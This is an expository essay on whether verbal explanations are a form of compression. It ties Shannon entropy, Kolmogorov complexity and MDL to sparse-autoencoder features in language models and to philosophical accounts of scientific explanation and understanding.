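# Whether natural-language explanations are a form of scientific compression

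## The question and the background it needs

Scientists mostly explain things in words. A long tradition in philosophy and computer science holds that explaining is a form of compression, because a good theory is a short description from which one can recover a long record of observations. The idea is easy to accept for equations, since an equation of motion and a starting position can replace a table of a pendulum's positions. It is less clear whether the words in an explanation work the same way or are a different kind of representation. The question has become practical in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks, because researchers there have a complete record of what they want to explain but still have to describe its parts in English.

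For example, Llama-3-8B, a language model that Meta released in 2024, computes a list of 4,096 numbers for each word or piece of a word in a sentence. In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) found a pattern in these lists related to grammatical gender, the property that makes French *table* feminine and German *Tisch* masculine. We can describe the pattern as a direction, which takes 4,096 numbers. We can also identify it as number 22860 in a dictionary of patterns that a small auxiliary network learned from the model's activity, or call it "noun gender".

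At 16 bits a number, the list of 4,096 numbers takes 65,536 bits. Its entry number takes only 15, because the dictionary has 32,768 entries, but the receiver must already have the dictionary, which contains about 134 million numbers. Replacing the entry number with English makes the message longer. "Noun gender" has eleven characters, or 88 bits in a plain computer encoding, and nobody could recover the list from those two words alone. Yet a person who knows some French learns from them what the entry number does not convey: which inputs should make the pattern appear, and which mistakes the model should make without it. This may be the same kind of shortening, with the reader's knowledge of grammar in place of the dictionary, or the words may do something that no code does.

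### From weights to features

A neural network is a function made of many simple arithmetic steps. It multiplies incoming numbers by stored numbers, adds up the results, and applies a simple function to each sum, such as one that turns negative numbers into zero. The stored numbers are called parameters, or weights, and the language model Llama-3-8B has about eight billion of them. During training, an automatic procedure runs the network on examples and adjusts each parameter slightly to reduce the network's error. For a language model, this is the error in predicting the next piece of text. After training, the parameters stay fixed.

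Activations, by contrast, change with every input. An activation is the list of numbers a model computes at one layer for one position in the input. The 8B model has 32 layers, and each list contains 4,096 numbers, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). The model turns each piece of text into a list, and each layer revises that list using the lists for earlier pieces. The model then uses the final list to compute a probability for every possible next piece. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes activations for a general audience as the "long lists of numbers" between the words that go in and the words that come out.

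A copy of a network's parameters is an accurate description of the network, since anyone who runs it gets exactly the network's outputs. But it fails as an explanation for two reasons. First, it is far too long. Reading the parameters of Llama-3-8B aloud at one number a second would take about 250 years. Second, it is not in terms that a person can reason with, so someone who heard every number would still not know why the model writes *elle* in one sentence and *il* in another. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, compare the interpretability researcher to a physicist who knows every particle and force perfectly and can move each atom at will. That knowledge does not obviously give the physicist an understanding of the larger system. Compression makes the description shorter, and much of the disagreement between the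 two sides is about whether it also puts the description in terms a person can reason with.

Neurons, the single positions in an activation, make poor units of study because one neuron can respond to several unrelated kinds of text. Brinkmann and colleagues cite a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Many researchers therefore look for directions instead. A direction is a fixed set of proportions across all 4,096 positions, and an activation can contain more or less of it, much as a walk to the north-east contains some north and some east. A feature is a direction, or another component of the activations, that responds to some property of the input. According to the superposition hypothesis, a network may have more features than its activations have positions. This requires that only a few of the features be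 active at a time.

The usual tool for finding such directions is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE. An autoencoder, as Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, define it, is a network that learns to reproduce its own input by way of a restricted internal code. In the sparse version the restriction falls on how many parts of the code are active at once. The SAE rewrites an activation $\mathbf{x}$ as

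$$\mathbf{x} = \mathbf{b} + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{v}_i + \boldsymbol{\epsilon}(\mathbf{x})$$

where $\mathbf{b}$ is a constant list, each $\mathbf{v}_i$ is one dictionary entry (a direction), $f_i(\mathbf{x})$ is the strength of that entry in this activation, and $\boldsymbol{\epsilon}(\mathbf{x})$ is the error left over. Training penalises both the error and the total strength of the active entries, so for any given input nearly all the $f_i$ are zero. Brinkmann and colleagues trained their SAE on activations from layer 16 over 250 million pieces of mostly English text, and gave it eight entries for every position in the activation.

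The rewriting loses some information. Brinkmann and colleagues replaced the real activation with the SAE's version and measured how well the model still predicted text, on a scale where 0 is the result with the activation set to zero and 1 is the result with the model intact. The score was 0.93 for English and 0.81 for Chinese.

This procedure makes no reference to meaning. Šekrst and Geld point out that directions nobody could interpret would satisfy the training objective just as well. The number 22860 only gives an entry's position in a table. A person or another language model usually adds the description later, by looking at the inputs on which the entry is most active and writing down what they seem to have in common. Anthropic likewise notes that the output of tools like SAEs needs to be interpreted.

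### Where the words come in

Interpretability researchers often divide their work into three steps. The first, mathematical description, breaks the network into unlabelled parts, such as neurons, directions or components of the parameters. The second, semantic description, describes what those parts mean or do. The third, validation, tests whether that description predicts how the network behaves. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) calls much the same steps decomposition, description and validation. The company Goodfire also uses this sequence, but it decomposes parameters, whereas most earlier work decomposed activations. In one language model that Goodfire decomposed this way, the parts were often active in coherent semantic or grammatical contexts, but somebody still had to identify those contexts.

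The gender case shows that labelling a part of a model takes several steps. Brinkmann and colleagues started from sentences in which linguists had marked the grammatical properties of every word. For each language, they trained a simple classifier to read gender off the model's activations, estimated how strongly each SAE entry influenced the classifier, and kept the 32 most influential entries. Entry 22860 was among them in all 15 languages that inflect for gender. This is good evidence that the entry has to do with gender, but the method measures its influence on the classifier rather than on the model's own behaviour.

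So they also intervened while the model translated sentences, forcing one hand-picked feature for a grammatical concept to an unusually high value. This often changed the translation in the expected way, for example from a feminine pronoun to a masculine one, and generally left other grammatical properties alone. It did not always work, and extreme values sometimes produced nonsense. This intervention tests the words more directly than the numbers, because a human reader can predict from the label "noun gender", but not from the bare direction, that pronouns should change and tenses should not.

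People can also give different labels to the same numbers inside a model. Sharkey and colleagues cite an experiment by Bolukbasi and colleagues on BERT, an older language model, in which people assigned dramatically different meanings to the same direction depending on which collection of texts supplied the examples. Brinkmann and colleagues expect a related problem with their own labels, since a model probably does not divide the world into human concepts. Sharkey and colleagues therefore treat every semantic description as a hypothesis until someone has tested it, and they criticize the field for too often skipping the test.

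The question about compression arises in the step from the mathematical description to the semantic one. The SAE is explicitly designed to produce short descriptions, with a few active entries in place of thousands of numbers, though researchers dispute whether these are still short once the dictionary is counted. Nobody has trained semantic labels such as "noun gender" to be short in that sense.

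### Three claims and a rival

"Explanations in words are compression" can mean at least three things, and it is easy to defend one of them with evidence for another.

The most modest claim is that words shorten the description of what they explain, given what the speakers share. This saving claim, as it is called here, is hardly controversial. For anyone who has studied French or German, "noun gender" stands in for a very long list of contexts. Turkish does not inflect for gender, so a speaker who knows only Turkish may need a paragraph of grammar first. The saving therefore depends on a codebook, which is the vocabulary and background knowledge that both sides must already have.

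The much stronger sufficiency claim is that how well words explain depends only on their length and accuracy. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that explanations compress but reject this claim, because a zip file is also a compression and does not obviously give anyone more understanding than the original file. The example is not decisive, since a defender can answer that people cannot unzip a file in their heads, so the zip file is not a short description for a human reader.

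A short, accurate description of a model's internal state can still fail to explain how the model reached its answer. When researchers asked Claude Haiku 3.5, an Anthropic model, for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, a feature for Texas became active before the model answered "Austin". When they replaced it with a feature for California, the model answered "Sacramento". Šekrst and Geld compare two phrases for the Texas state of the network, "the state where Dallas is" and "the Lone Star State", and imagine a decoder that recovers Texas, and only Texas, from either. The second phrase is shorter, but the first shows how the model got from the question to the answer. Length and accuracy, as this decoder measures them, give no reason to prefer the first. Someone who thinks length and accuracy are sufficient can reply that the decoder has the wrong target, and that the first phrase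 is more accurate about the route from Dallas to Austin. That seems right, but someone then has to decide that the route is worth recovering, and that decision can't be based on length or accuracy alone.

The transfer claim, which is specific to networks, is that shortening a network's mathematical description also shortens a correct verbal one. If it holds, researchers can optimise the mathematics and expect readable labels to follow. What Sharkey and colleagues call feature absorption is a reason to doubt this claim, even for someone who accepts the saving claim. Suppose a dictionary has one entry for words that begin with "e" and another for "elephant". Describing the word "elephant" then takes both entries. If training folds the first-letter information into the elephant entry, only one entry has to be active instead of two, and the dictionary is no bigger. But the correct label for the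 other entry is now "begins with e, except elephant". The mathematical description has become shorter and the verbal one longer, though both labels are still much shorter than a list of cases.

Sharkey and colleagues also mention the extreme case of a dictionary so large and sparse that every data point has its own entry, which they consider clearly less interpretable. This is weaker evidence against the transfer claim than the elephant example, because minimum description length counts the bits for the model together with the bits for the data, and with such a large dictionary the description would not be short.

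Those who hold the rival view can accept that words save space. They object that a description is true or false of its object, while a code word only identifies the object. If entry 22860 responded to nouns for people and animals, the label "noun gender" would be wrong, but the number 22860 would still identify the entry. Ayonrinde and Jaburi write that "to be able to represent, you must be able to misrepresent." They are discussing patterns of activations, but the rule applies equally to labels. Šekrst and Geld argue that a sentence can contain enough information to recover an activation exactly and still be wrong about what the activation does. They borrow an example from the philosopher Saul Kripke, in which the length of a stick in Paris once fixed what "one metre" referred to without describing what a metre is. If a sentence can identify an activation without describing it correctly,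 then recovery, which is all that a code needs, cannot by itself measure how good the description is.

Those who favour compression can reply that a false label makes the whole message longer, because each wrong prediction needs a correction. Anyone who uses "noun gender" to predict when the imagined people-and-animals entry is active, for example, will get *table* wrong. A true label would then be one that leaves few corrections to send. This reply works only if the length of an explanation includes the corrections as well as the label, and is measured relative to what the reader already knows.

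## What compression means in mathematics

To count corrections as part of a message, we need a common unit for labels and corrections so that we can add them, and a way to leave out what the reader already knows. Mathematicians have worked out both, but they use "compression" for several different things, and a result that holds for one can fail for another.

### Code length and prediction

The unit is the bit, and the rule for counting bits comes from the mathematician Claude Shannon. Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, treated a message as one choice from a known set of possible messages, and set aside what the messages mean. Sender and receiver agree on a code before they start. If some messages are more probable than others, they save bits by giving the probable ones short codewords. The ideal length for a message $x$ with probability $p(x)$ is

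$$L(x) = \log_2 \frac{1}{p(x)}$$

An event with probability 1/2 takes one bit to encode, and an event with probability 1/8 takes three. In one of Shannon's examples, a source produces A half the time, B a quarter of the time, and C and D an eighth of the time each. The codewords 0, 10, 110 and 111 use an average of 1.75 bits per letter, whereas codewords of equal length need 2. Shannon proved that no code for this source can use fewer than 1.75 bits per letter on average, and this minimum is the entropy of the source.

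No codeword may be the beginning of another, or the receiver could not tell where one ends. The codewords therefore cannot all be short. Once A has the codeword 0, every other codeword must start with 1, so A has used up half of the available strings. In general, a codeword of $\ell$ bits uses up a share $2^{-\ell}$ of them, and these shares, like probabilities, cannot add up to more than 1. Every code therefore corresponds to a set of probabilities, and vice versa. Grünwald (2004) calls this the most important observation in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*.

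This is why a good predictor is a good compressor. Suppose a predictor gives a probability to every next letter of a text, based on the letters so far. Sender and receiver can build a code from those probabilities, and the encoded text is then about as many bits long as the sum of $\log_2(1/p)$ over its letters, where $p$ is the probability the predictor gave to the letter that came. The higher those probabilities, the shorter the message. Developers train language models to reduce this same sum, though usually not to send messages.

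Shannon estimated that ordinary English is about 50% redundant, counting only patterns that span up to about eight letters. One of his methods was to delete letters from a passage and ask someone to restore them. If a person can restore the text with half the letters gone, the redundancy must be above 50%. But this works only for someone who knows English, and anyone else would need all the letters.

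If a predictor assigns the wrong probabilities to a source, the receiver can still decode every letter exactly, but the message is longer on average than it would be with the true probabilities. This supports the reply that a false label makes the whole message longer. It also means that exact recovery is not evidence that the beliefs behind a code are true.

### Lossless and lossy compression

A lossless code returns the original exactly, while a lossy code returns an approximation and uses fewer bits. Conklin's *I am, myself, a lossy compression* gives the example of a phone photograph that would take about 25 megabytes if it stored every pixel's colour, but takes about 3 as a JPEG and looks the same. Quantities that vary continuously require a lossy code, because an exact value would need infinitely many digits. Computers store activations as rounded numbers, so lossless coding is possible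 for them, but the sixteenth bit of each number rarely matters to someone who wants to explain an activation.

For lossy codes, Shannon asked how few bits will do if the average error must stay below a given level. The number of bits is the rate, and the error is the distortion. The best-known case is a number drawn from a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution, with distortion measured as the average squared error $D$. The lowest possible rate is then

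$$R = \frac{1}{2}\log_2 \frac{\sigma^2}{D}$$

bits for each number, or each dimension of a list, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the distribution and $D$ is no larger than $\sigma^2$. Shannon stated the result in bits per second for a noise signal, and dividing by the number of independent samples per second gives this form.

If $D$ equals $\sigma^2$, the rate is zero, because a receiver can achieve that error by always guessing the average. Each additional bit per number divides the squared error by four. Researchers often report the fraction of variance explained, which is $1 - D/\sigma^2$. A score of 0.75 requires one bit per number, and a score of 0.99 requires about 3.3. For a list of 4,096 independent Gaussian numbers, like the lists in Llama-3-8B but with simpler statistics, a score of 0.75 requires 4,096 bits and a score of 0.99 about 13,600, compared with 65,536 for the stored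 list.

Real activations are not independent Gaussian numbers, but Shannon also showed that, for a given variance and squared error, Gaussian noise takes the most bits to send. The figures are therefore upper limits on what the best code would need, provided that the sender codes many activations together. Any pattern in the activations reduces the number of bits further.

### The shortest program

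Entropy is a property of a source, so it depends on what else the source might have sent. Suppose a sender will transmit one of two novels, and the receiver owns copies of both. A single bit is then enough, however long the novels are. *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* (Grünwald and Vitányi, 2008) quotes Andrei Kolmogorov, who accepted the probabilistic measure for a stream of congratulatory telegrams but thought it unclear how to apply it to a novel. A scientist with one record to explain often has the same difficulty, because nobody knows which other records might have turned up or how probable each was.

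In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff, Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin independently proposed a measure for single objects. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string $x$ is the length of the shortest program that prints $x$ and then stops:

$$K(x) = \min\{\,\ell(p) : U(p) = x\,\}$$

Here $U$ is a fixed general-purpose programming language, and $\ell(p)$ is the length of the program $p$ in bits. Grünwald reports that Solomonoff's paper contained the idea that the ultimate model of some data is the shortest program that prints them. This is a strong form of the view that explaining is compressing.

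Grünwald illustrates the measure with sequences of 10,000 bits. One repeats 0001, and a one-line program prints it. Another comes from tossing a fair coin, and its shortest program almost certainly has to contain the whole sequence. There are far fewer short programs than sequences, so fewer than one in a million such sequences can be shortened by more than 20 bits. A short program can also print the digits of pi, even though they look as patternless as the coin tosses.

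The measure seems to depend on the programming language. The invariance theorem limits how much. If someone writes a program in language A that translates programs from language B, then any program in B becomes a program in A at the cost of adding the translator. The same works in the other direction, so for every string $x$

$$|K_A(x) - K_B(x)| \le c$$

where the constant $c$ depends on the two languages but not on $x$. For a record of billions of bits, the constant hardly matters. For short strings it can be larger than everything else, and the verbal labels in interpretability are very short. "Noun gender" takes 88 bits in plain encoding, which is far less than a translator between two ordinary programming languages. The theorem therefore gives no assurance that one short label is simpler than another in any language-independent sense.

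There is also no general way to compute $K$. Suppose a program could. A second program could then use it to search through all strings in order and print the first one whose complexity exceeds a number much larger than the combined length of both programs. Together, the two programs would then be shorter than the shortest program that prints that string, which is a contradiction. We can still find upper limits, because $K(x)$ is at most the length of any program that prints $x$, but we cannot in general prove that no shorter program exists.

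Short descriptions can also be hard to find. Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, studied description length for Transformers, the kind of network behind most language models. They built one by hand that solves a small algorithmic task and has a short description. Their measure of description length correctly favoured it, but standard training methods starting from random parameters did not find such a solution. The length of the shortest description anyone has found is therefore weak evidence about how short a description could be.

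The conditional version of the measure, $K(x \mid y)$, bears most directly on language. It is the length of the shortest program that prints $x$ when given $y$ as input, where $y$ does not count toward the program's length. The saving claim depends on this version, with $y$ as the speakers' shared codebook. Grünwald and Vitányi quote Kolmogorov's example of a map, which contains a lot of information about a region even though the fine structure of its paper and ink is unrelated to that of the land.

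This freedom is easy to abuse, because if $y$ already contains $x$, then $K(x \mid y)$ is close to zero for any $x$. Similarly, Grünwald points out that with ordinary codes, anyone who has already seen the data can design a code that represents exactly those data by the single digit 1. A saving is meaningful only if the sender and receiver agree on the codebook before they see the data, or count its length as part of the message. A scientist who coins a term for one puzzling result can then refer to it briefly, but has not compressed anything until the term also helps with other results.

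### Pattern and noise

Because nobody can compute $K$, the information theorist Jorma Rissanen proposed a practical substitute in 1978, the minimum description length principle, or MDL. It replaces the programming language with a more limited way of describing data, in which one can find the shortest description. In its simplest form the message has two parts. The sender first describes a hypothesis $H$ and then describes the data $D$ with the help of that hypothesis. The best hypothesis is the one that minimises

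$$L(H) + L(D \mid H)$$

Grünwald's example is a set of points on a graph. A polynomial of degree $n-1$ can pass exactly through any $n$ points, which leaves no errors to send, but it needs as many coefficients as there are points. A straight line needs only two coefficients but may leave large errors. The shortest total description, counting both the curve and the errors, usually comes from a fairly simple curve that fits well but not perfectly.

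The two parts also give a working definition of pattern as what the hypothesis describes, and of noise as whatever the sender must still spell out. In Rissanen's view, what counts as noise depends on the chosen class of hypotheses, and calling it noise doesn't assume that some true random process produced the data. For example, the digits of pi are pure noise to a receiver whose hypotheses are all biased coins, but almost pure pattern to a receiver with a general programming language. Someone who calls the rest of a record noise may therefore not have thought of the right hypothesis.

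A message need not include the hypothesis. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a prequential code, in which sender and receiver start with the same untrained network and training procedure. The sender encodes the first few labels (the correct answers for a set of inputs) using the untrained network's predictions. Both sides then train on those labels, use the improved network to code the next few, and so on. At the end the receiver has all the labels and can also reproduce the trained network without having been sent its parameters.

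Yang and colleagues compare the length of this message with how long it would have been if the sender and receiver had both started with the fully trained network. They call the difference the regret, and interpret it as the part of the message's length due to the model. In their experiments on two collections of images, the regret had a correlation of 0.9 or higher with how much worse networks did on new images than on the training images.

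They also point out that studies of neural networks use "compression" for different objects. Some measure the information in a network's weights, and others measure the information in its internal representations. Yang and colleagues prove an inequality that connects the two, but a short code for one is not necessarily a short code for the other. A verbal label describes a part of the network, so it may not compress the training data or the full set of weights.

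### A sentence about a coin

Take a record of 1,000 coin flips, 900 of which landed heads. One bit for each flip makes 1,000 bits. If sender and receiver both expect heads nine times in ten, each head costs $\log_2(1/0.9)$, or 0.15 bits, and each tail costs $\log_2(1/0.1)$, or 3.32 bits. The flips then cost

$$900 \times 0.152 + 100 \times 3.322 \approx 469 \text{ bits}$$

The receiver must also learn the bias. With $n$ flips, a precision of roughly $1/\sqrt{n}$ is enough, because chance alone moves the proportion of heads by about that much. This leaves about 32 values to choose from, which takes 5 bits, in line with the general result that each parameter takes about $\frac{1}{2}\log_2 n$ bits plus a small constant. The total is about 474 bits, less than half the raw record. Being more exact would not help. Saying that exactly 900 flips landed heads takes 10 bits, and saying which ones takes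 another 464, so the total is again about 474.

The sentence "about nine in ten land heads" corresponds to $L(H)$, the 5 bits for the bias, and the word "about" corresponds to the rounding. Nothing in the sentence corresponds to the other 469 bits, so a hearer who has only the sentence can't recover the record. Those bits specify only which flips came up tails, and most people would not mind their absence from an explanation. If the flips were independent, the sentence contains the whole pattern without any of the noise.

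The sentence takes 5 bits only if the two sides have already agreed on a list of 32 such sentences. Otherwise, its 28 characters take 224 bits in plain encoding, or about 67 using Shannon's figure for the redundancy of English. At any of these lengths, the sentence saves more bits than it adds over 1,000 flips. But a record of 100 flips with 90 heads would take 47 bits given the bias, so adding the sentence at 67 bits would make the message longer than the raw record. Whether the sentence compresses anything therefore depends on how much data it covers and how much of the codebook the two sides already share.

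To use the sentence as a code, the hearer must also know two things it does not state, the number of flips and how to turn a proportion into code lengths, and must assume that the order of the flips does not matter. A sentence can be true and save bits while missing most of the pattern. Suppose the record was 900 heads in a row followed by 100 tails. The sentence would still be true, and the flips would still take 469 bits under the code that goes with it, but "heads until flip 900, then tails" would leave nothing more to send.

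The example also shows what a hearer loses by relying on a false sentence. For each sentence, the following table gives the length of the flips under its code and the number of mistakes a hearer would make by always betting on the more likely side.

| Sentence | Bits for the flips | Wrong bets |
|---|---|---|
| About nine in ten land heads | 469 | 100 |
| About six in ten land heads | 795 | 100 |
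| About one in ten land heads | 3,005 | 900 |

The false claim that one in ten tosses lands heads makes the message three times as long as the raw record. The compression view can distinguish true labels from false ones only if false labels lengthen the message in this way. But a hearer who only places bets does no worse with the false claim that six in ten tosses land heads than with the truth.

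The prequential code gives much the same total without a sentence stating the bias. The sender and receiver can both start by treating heads and tails as equally likely and, after each flip, set the probability of heads to (heads so far + 1) / (flips so far + 2). The record then takes 474 bits, whatever the order of the flips. The regret is 5.4 bits, about as many as it would take to state the bias. Someone who identifies explanation with compression has to say whether this message explains the record as well as the two-part one does. They could answer that the receiver learns the bias either way. That seems fair for a single number, but it is less convincing for a trained network, because the receiver then has a set of parameters that nobody understands.

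### What the mathematics leaves open

Applying any of these measures requires choosing a description language. Grünwald warns that in two-part MDL, the same hypothesis can be long in one code and short in another. This is close to the philosopher Nelson Goodman's problem about the invented colour word "grue".

A later version of MDL avoids part of the difficulty by counting how many distinguishable hypotheses a model contains, a number that does not depend on notation. Grünwald describes a test on two formulas from psychology for how bright a light seems, each with two adjustable numbers. When researchers generated small samples from one formula, the other fitted them better in 67% of trials because it was more flexible. The later version of MDL detects this difference, which counting adjustable numbers would miss. But it gives a complete procedure only for fairly simple, well-behaved families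 of models.

For neural networks, Shaw and colleagues show that the code for the weights is a potentially arbitrary choice. They prove that some codes are universal, meaning that they compress every dataset as well as any other two-part code, up to an additive constant. They acknowledge that this constant becomes negligible only as datasets grow more complex. Real datasets are finite, so the choice remains partly arbitrary. The same problem affects sparse autoencoders, where the description length depends on how one counts the bits for the dictionary.

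Lossy compression also requires someone to decide which errors matter. Shannon's theory accepts any reasonable measure of the distance between the original and what the receiver recovers. Squared error is convenient, but Shannon also mentions the share of words that a listener misunderstands, and thought that experiments could in principle determine such a measure. Conklin notes that an MP3 file, which leaves out sounds that people can't hear, would probably lose the whole content of a recorded dog whistle. In the coin example, a hearer who counts wrong bets has no reason to prefer "nine in ten" to "six in ten", but one who counts bits has a strong reason to. The theory gives the shortest code for either measure of error, but the choice of measure has to depend on what the hearer wants to do.

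Code length also leaves out decoding time. Shannon observed that the digits of pi need no channel, because the receiver could build a machine to compute them, but added that this may be impractical. Kolmogorov complexity likewise ignores how long the shortest program runs. The physicist Charles Bennett called the running time of a nearly shortest program the logical depth of its output. Another approach is to allow only programs that finish within fixed limits on steps and memory, as Shaw and colleagues do when they relate program length to Transformers of limited size.

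Time limits matter for the reply that people cannot unzip a file in their heads. Making that reply precise would require replacing the programming language with a person who has limited time and memory, and counting only descriptions that this person can use. Psychologists would have to measure how much people can work out from a description, and how quickly, because this can't be derived from the formulas.

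## Whether a scientific explanation is a compression

The idea that science compresses is older than the mathematics of compression. The physicist Ernst Mach wrote in 1894 that science saves people the trouble of new experience. Someone who knows the acceleration of gravity and Galileo's laws of falling bodies can work out any fall without watching it, and Mach thought natural laws were nothing more than "concise, abridged description" of this kind. Wheeler (2019), in *Compressibility and the Algorithmic Theory of Laws*, quotes Mach alongside the physicist Paul Davies, who wrote a century later that "the job of the scientist is to find a suitable compression". By then, Solomonoff's shortest program had given the idea a precise form. Chaitin's dictum that "comprehension is compression" is the bluntest statement of the idea, and Queloz and Beckmann (2026) discuss it at length in *Why We Care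 About Understanding*.

Wheeler defends the theory that a law of nature is a rule used in the most compact encoding of everything observable. Someone could accept this theory and still deny that explaining is compressing, because a law's shortness might not be what makes it explanatory. To get from laws to explanations, we need an account of what makes an explanation good.

### Explanation as unification

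The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Explanation* credits Carl Hempel with the most influential statement of the view that explanations are derivations from laws. For example, to explain why a metal bar rusted, we derive that it rusted from the moisture in the air, the composition of the bar and a law that connects them with rust. Hempel and Paul Oppenheim pointed out in 1948 that derivation is not enough to explain a law. We can join Kepler's laws of planetary motion to Boyle's law of gases with "and", then derive Kepler's laws from the result, but this derivation doesn't explain Kepler's laws.

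In *Explanation and Scientific Understanding*, Friedman (1974) proposed that we understand the world better when we have to accept fewer independent facts without explanation. One of his examples is the kinetic theory of gases. Before it, physicists had to accept separately that gases obey Boyle's law and that they diffuse at certain rates. The theory let them derive both from the assumption that gases consist of molecules that obey the laws of mechanics. Merely joining the two laws with "and" would not have reduced the number of independent facts. But independent facts are hard to count. Friedman treated one statement as independent of another if someone could have enough evidence for the first without having enough for the second. Kitcher (1976) objected that the resulting definition of explanation left out explanations that combine several independent laws.

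Kitcher (1981, 1989) counts patterns of argument instead of facts. A pattern is an argument with blanks in it and instructions for filling them. In Newton's mechanics, one pattern covers many motions: list the forces on a body, add them, and derive its path. The best explanations belong to the set of arguments that yields the most conclusions from the fewest patterns. Kitcher also required strict limits on what can go into the blanks, because otherwise one pattern would explain everything: "God wanted this to happen, and whatever God wants happens." Code length excludes this pattern without a separate rule, because the sender must still encode the whole event to fill the blank and so saves no bits.

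Hempel excluded understanding from the theory of explanation because bad explanations can also make people feel that they understand. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021), Friedman replied that knowledge also involves a state of mind, belief, yet few people conclude that knowledge is merely subjective. This reply allowed later philosophers to ask what state of mind a good explanation produces.

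### Understanding as compression

*Understanding as Compression* (Wilkenfeld, 2019) gives the most developed answer in terms of code length. It starts with students who have just crammed for a logic exam. They might recite more facts about logic than their teacher, including a proof of 20 or 30 steps that the teacher has never memorised. But the teacher can rebuild the proof from some remembered basic facts, rules and strategies. Wilkenfeld argues that understanding logic means being able to do this.

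Under Wilkenfeld's definition, one person understands a thing better than another, in a given context, to the extent that she can generate more useful information about it from a shorter, accurate description. She needs a representation, such as the rules of a logic, and a process for unpacking it, such as skill at proofs by induction. She also needs some sense of which information is relevant. Wilkenfeld measures the description's length by two-part MDL (minimum description length).

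The definition is therefore relative to a person. A computer might shorten a proof by exploiting runs of similar symbols, but hardly anyone could remember a proof that way, so Wilkenfeld does not count it as a way for people to understand a proof. The definition is also relative to a context, which determines what kind of information is useful. For example, the fonts in a logic textbook are irrelevant when a teacher is marking an exam. Wilkenfeld's six-year-old daughter understands why he was late home when he tells her that a meeting ran long, although she can generate almost no further information from that explanation. His spouse has been stuck in meetings before and can generate much more from it, so she understands his lateness better.

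Accuracy is the least settled part of the definition. Some philosophers think that chemists who believed in phlogiston, a substance that burning things were thought to release, understood combustion to some degree. Wilkenfeld requires accuracy but says that anyone convinced by such cases can drop the requirement. He also discusses 22 data points scattered around a quadratic curve. A tenth-degree polynomial fits the points more closely, and describing them with it takes less information than giving the quadratic curve and 22 exact errors. He concedes that the more complicated curve gives more understanding of those 22 points alone. The quadratic curve is better only for someone who also cares about points not yet measured.

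A list of facts leaves out how the facts are connected. Morales Carbonell (2023) adds these connections to the account in *Compressing Graphs*. He models what a person understands as a graph, in which points stand for items and lines for the connections between them. In one of his examples, the points a, b, c and d have four connections: a–b, b–c, a–c and c–d. Instead of listing them, we can say that every pair of points is connected except a–d and b–d. For large graphs, this kind of two-part message, a summary followed by corrections, can be much shorter than a full list.

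A false summary without corrections would be even shorter, and Morales Carbonell acknowledges in a note in *Compressing Graphs* that introducing falsehoods can make a graph more compressible. He also observes that the smallest format is not always the most useful. A table with a cell for every possible connection takes more space than a list of the actual connections, but makes it quicker to check whether two points are connected.

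Queloz and Beckmann explain why people want understanding in a compressed form at all. We need to predict what will happen, and we have limited memories. We also need to show others that we are competent, and to teach them. They express the trade-off as a search for the model $M$ that minimises

$$L(D_{\text{future}} \mid M) + \lambda L(M)$$

where $D_{\text{future}}$ is data that nobody has yet collected and $\lambda$ is the weight on keeping the model short. With $\lambda = 1$ and past data in place of future data, this is two-part MDL. A theoretical physicist may have reason to choose a high $\lambda$ and an ethnographer a low one, so the best model depends on a number that the data don't supply. They reject Chaitin's dictum as an identity and call compression the "representational shadow" of understanding. In their view, to understand a subject is to have a mental model of how its parts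 are related. A good model makes prediction possible, and prediction makes compression possible. An explanation is then an attempt to give someone else such a model.

### The compressionist's argument

Put together, these accounts suggest the following argument.

1. The facts that scientists explain contain patterns, so they have a description shorter than a full list.
2. To understand the facts is to have such a description and be able to unpack it.
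3. Of two descriptions from which a person can recover the same facts, the shorter gives more understanding.
4. An explanation is good to the extent that it gives its hearer understanding.

It follows that an explanation is good to the extent that it compresses the facts for its hearer. This extends the sufficiency claim from words to explanations of any kind. Hempel would have objected to the link between explanation and understanding. The other steps face more specific difficulties, the first being that the facts may have no shorter description.

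### Whether empirical data can be compressed

McAllister (2003), in *Algorithmic randomness in empirical data*, argues that scientific explanations do not compress empirical data. Every measurement reflects the phenomenon being studied, but also dirt, friction, vibration, temperature changes and the scientist's own habits. These disturbances follow no pattern, so McAllister concludes that no program shorter than the data can reproduce the data exactly. His claim is about raw, uncorrected data.

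One of his examples is Johann Balmer's formula for the wavelengths of light that hydrogen emits,

$$\lambda = B\,\frac{n^2}{n^2 - 2^2}$$

where $\lambda$ is now a wavelength, $B$ is a constant and $n$ is a whole number greater than 2. The formula agreed with Balmer's data to within one part in 40,000. McAllister calls this impressive but denies that it is a compression, because the formula does not generate the measured values exactly.

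A two-part message can use an inexact formula, because the sender also transmits the digits that the formula leaves undetermined. If a wavelength could otherwise lie anywhere in a range about as wide as the wavelength itself, a formula as accurate as Balmer's saves roughly 14 bits for each spectral line. Balmer started from four lines, which would save about 57 bits, but stating the formula and its constant might take that many. Thirty lines would save over 400 bits if the fit stayed as close, and the formula would be no longer. Whether Balmer's law compresses the data therefore depends on how many lines we count.

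Twardy, Gardner and Dowe replied to McAllister in 2005 by pointing out that researchers in fields from protein structure to wildfire prediction have compressed their data using minimum message length, a close relative of MDL. The message gives a pattern and then each data point's distance from it. McAllister (2005), in *Algorithmic Compression of Empirical Data*, answered that such a message has as many entries as the original data, so the message is infinite if the data are. Wheeler responds that nobody has shown the universe to contain infinitely much data. A better response is that the same reasoning would rule out ordinary codes as compression. Shannon's code for four letters saves an average of a quarter of a bit per letter, however long the source runs.

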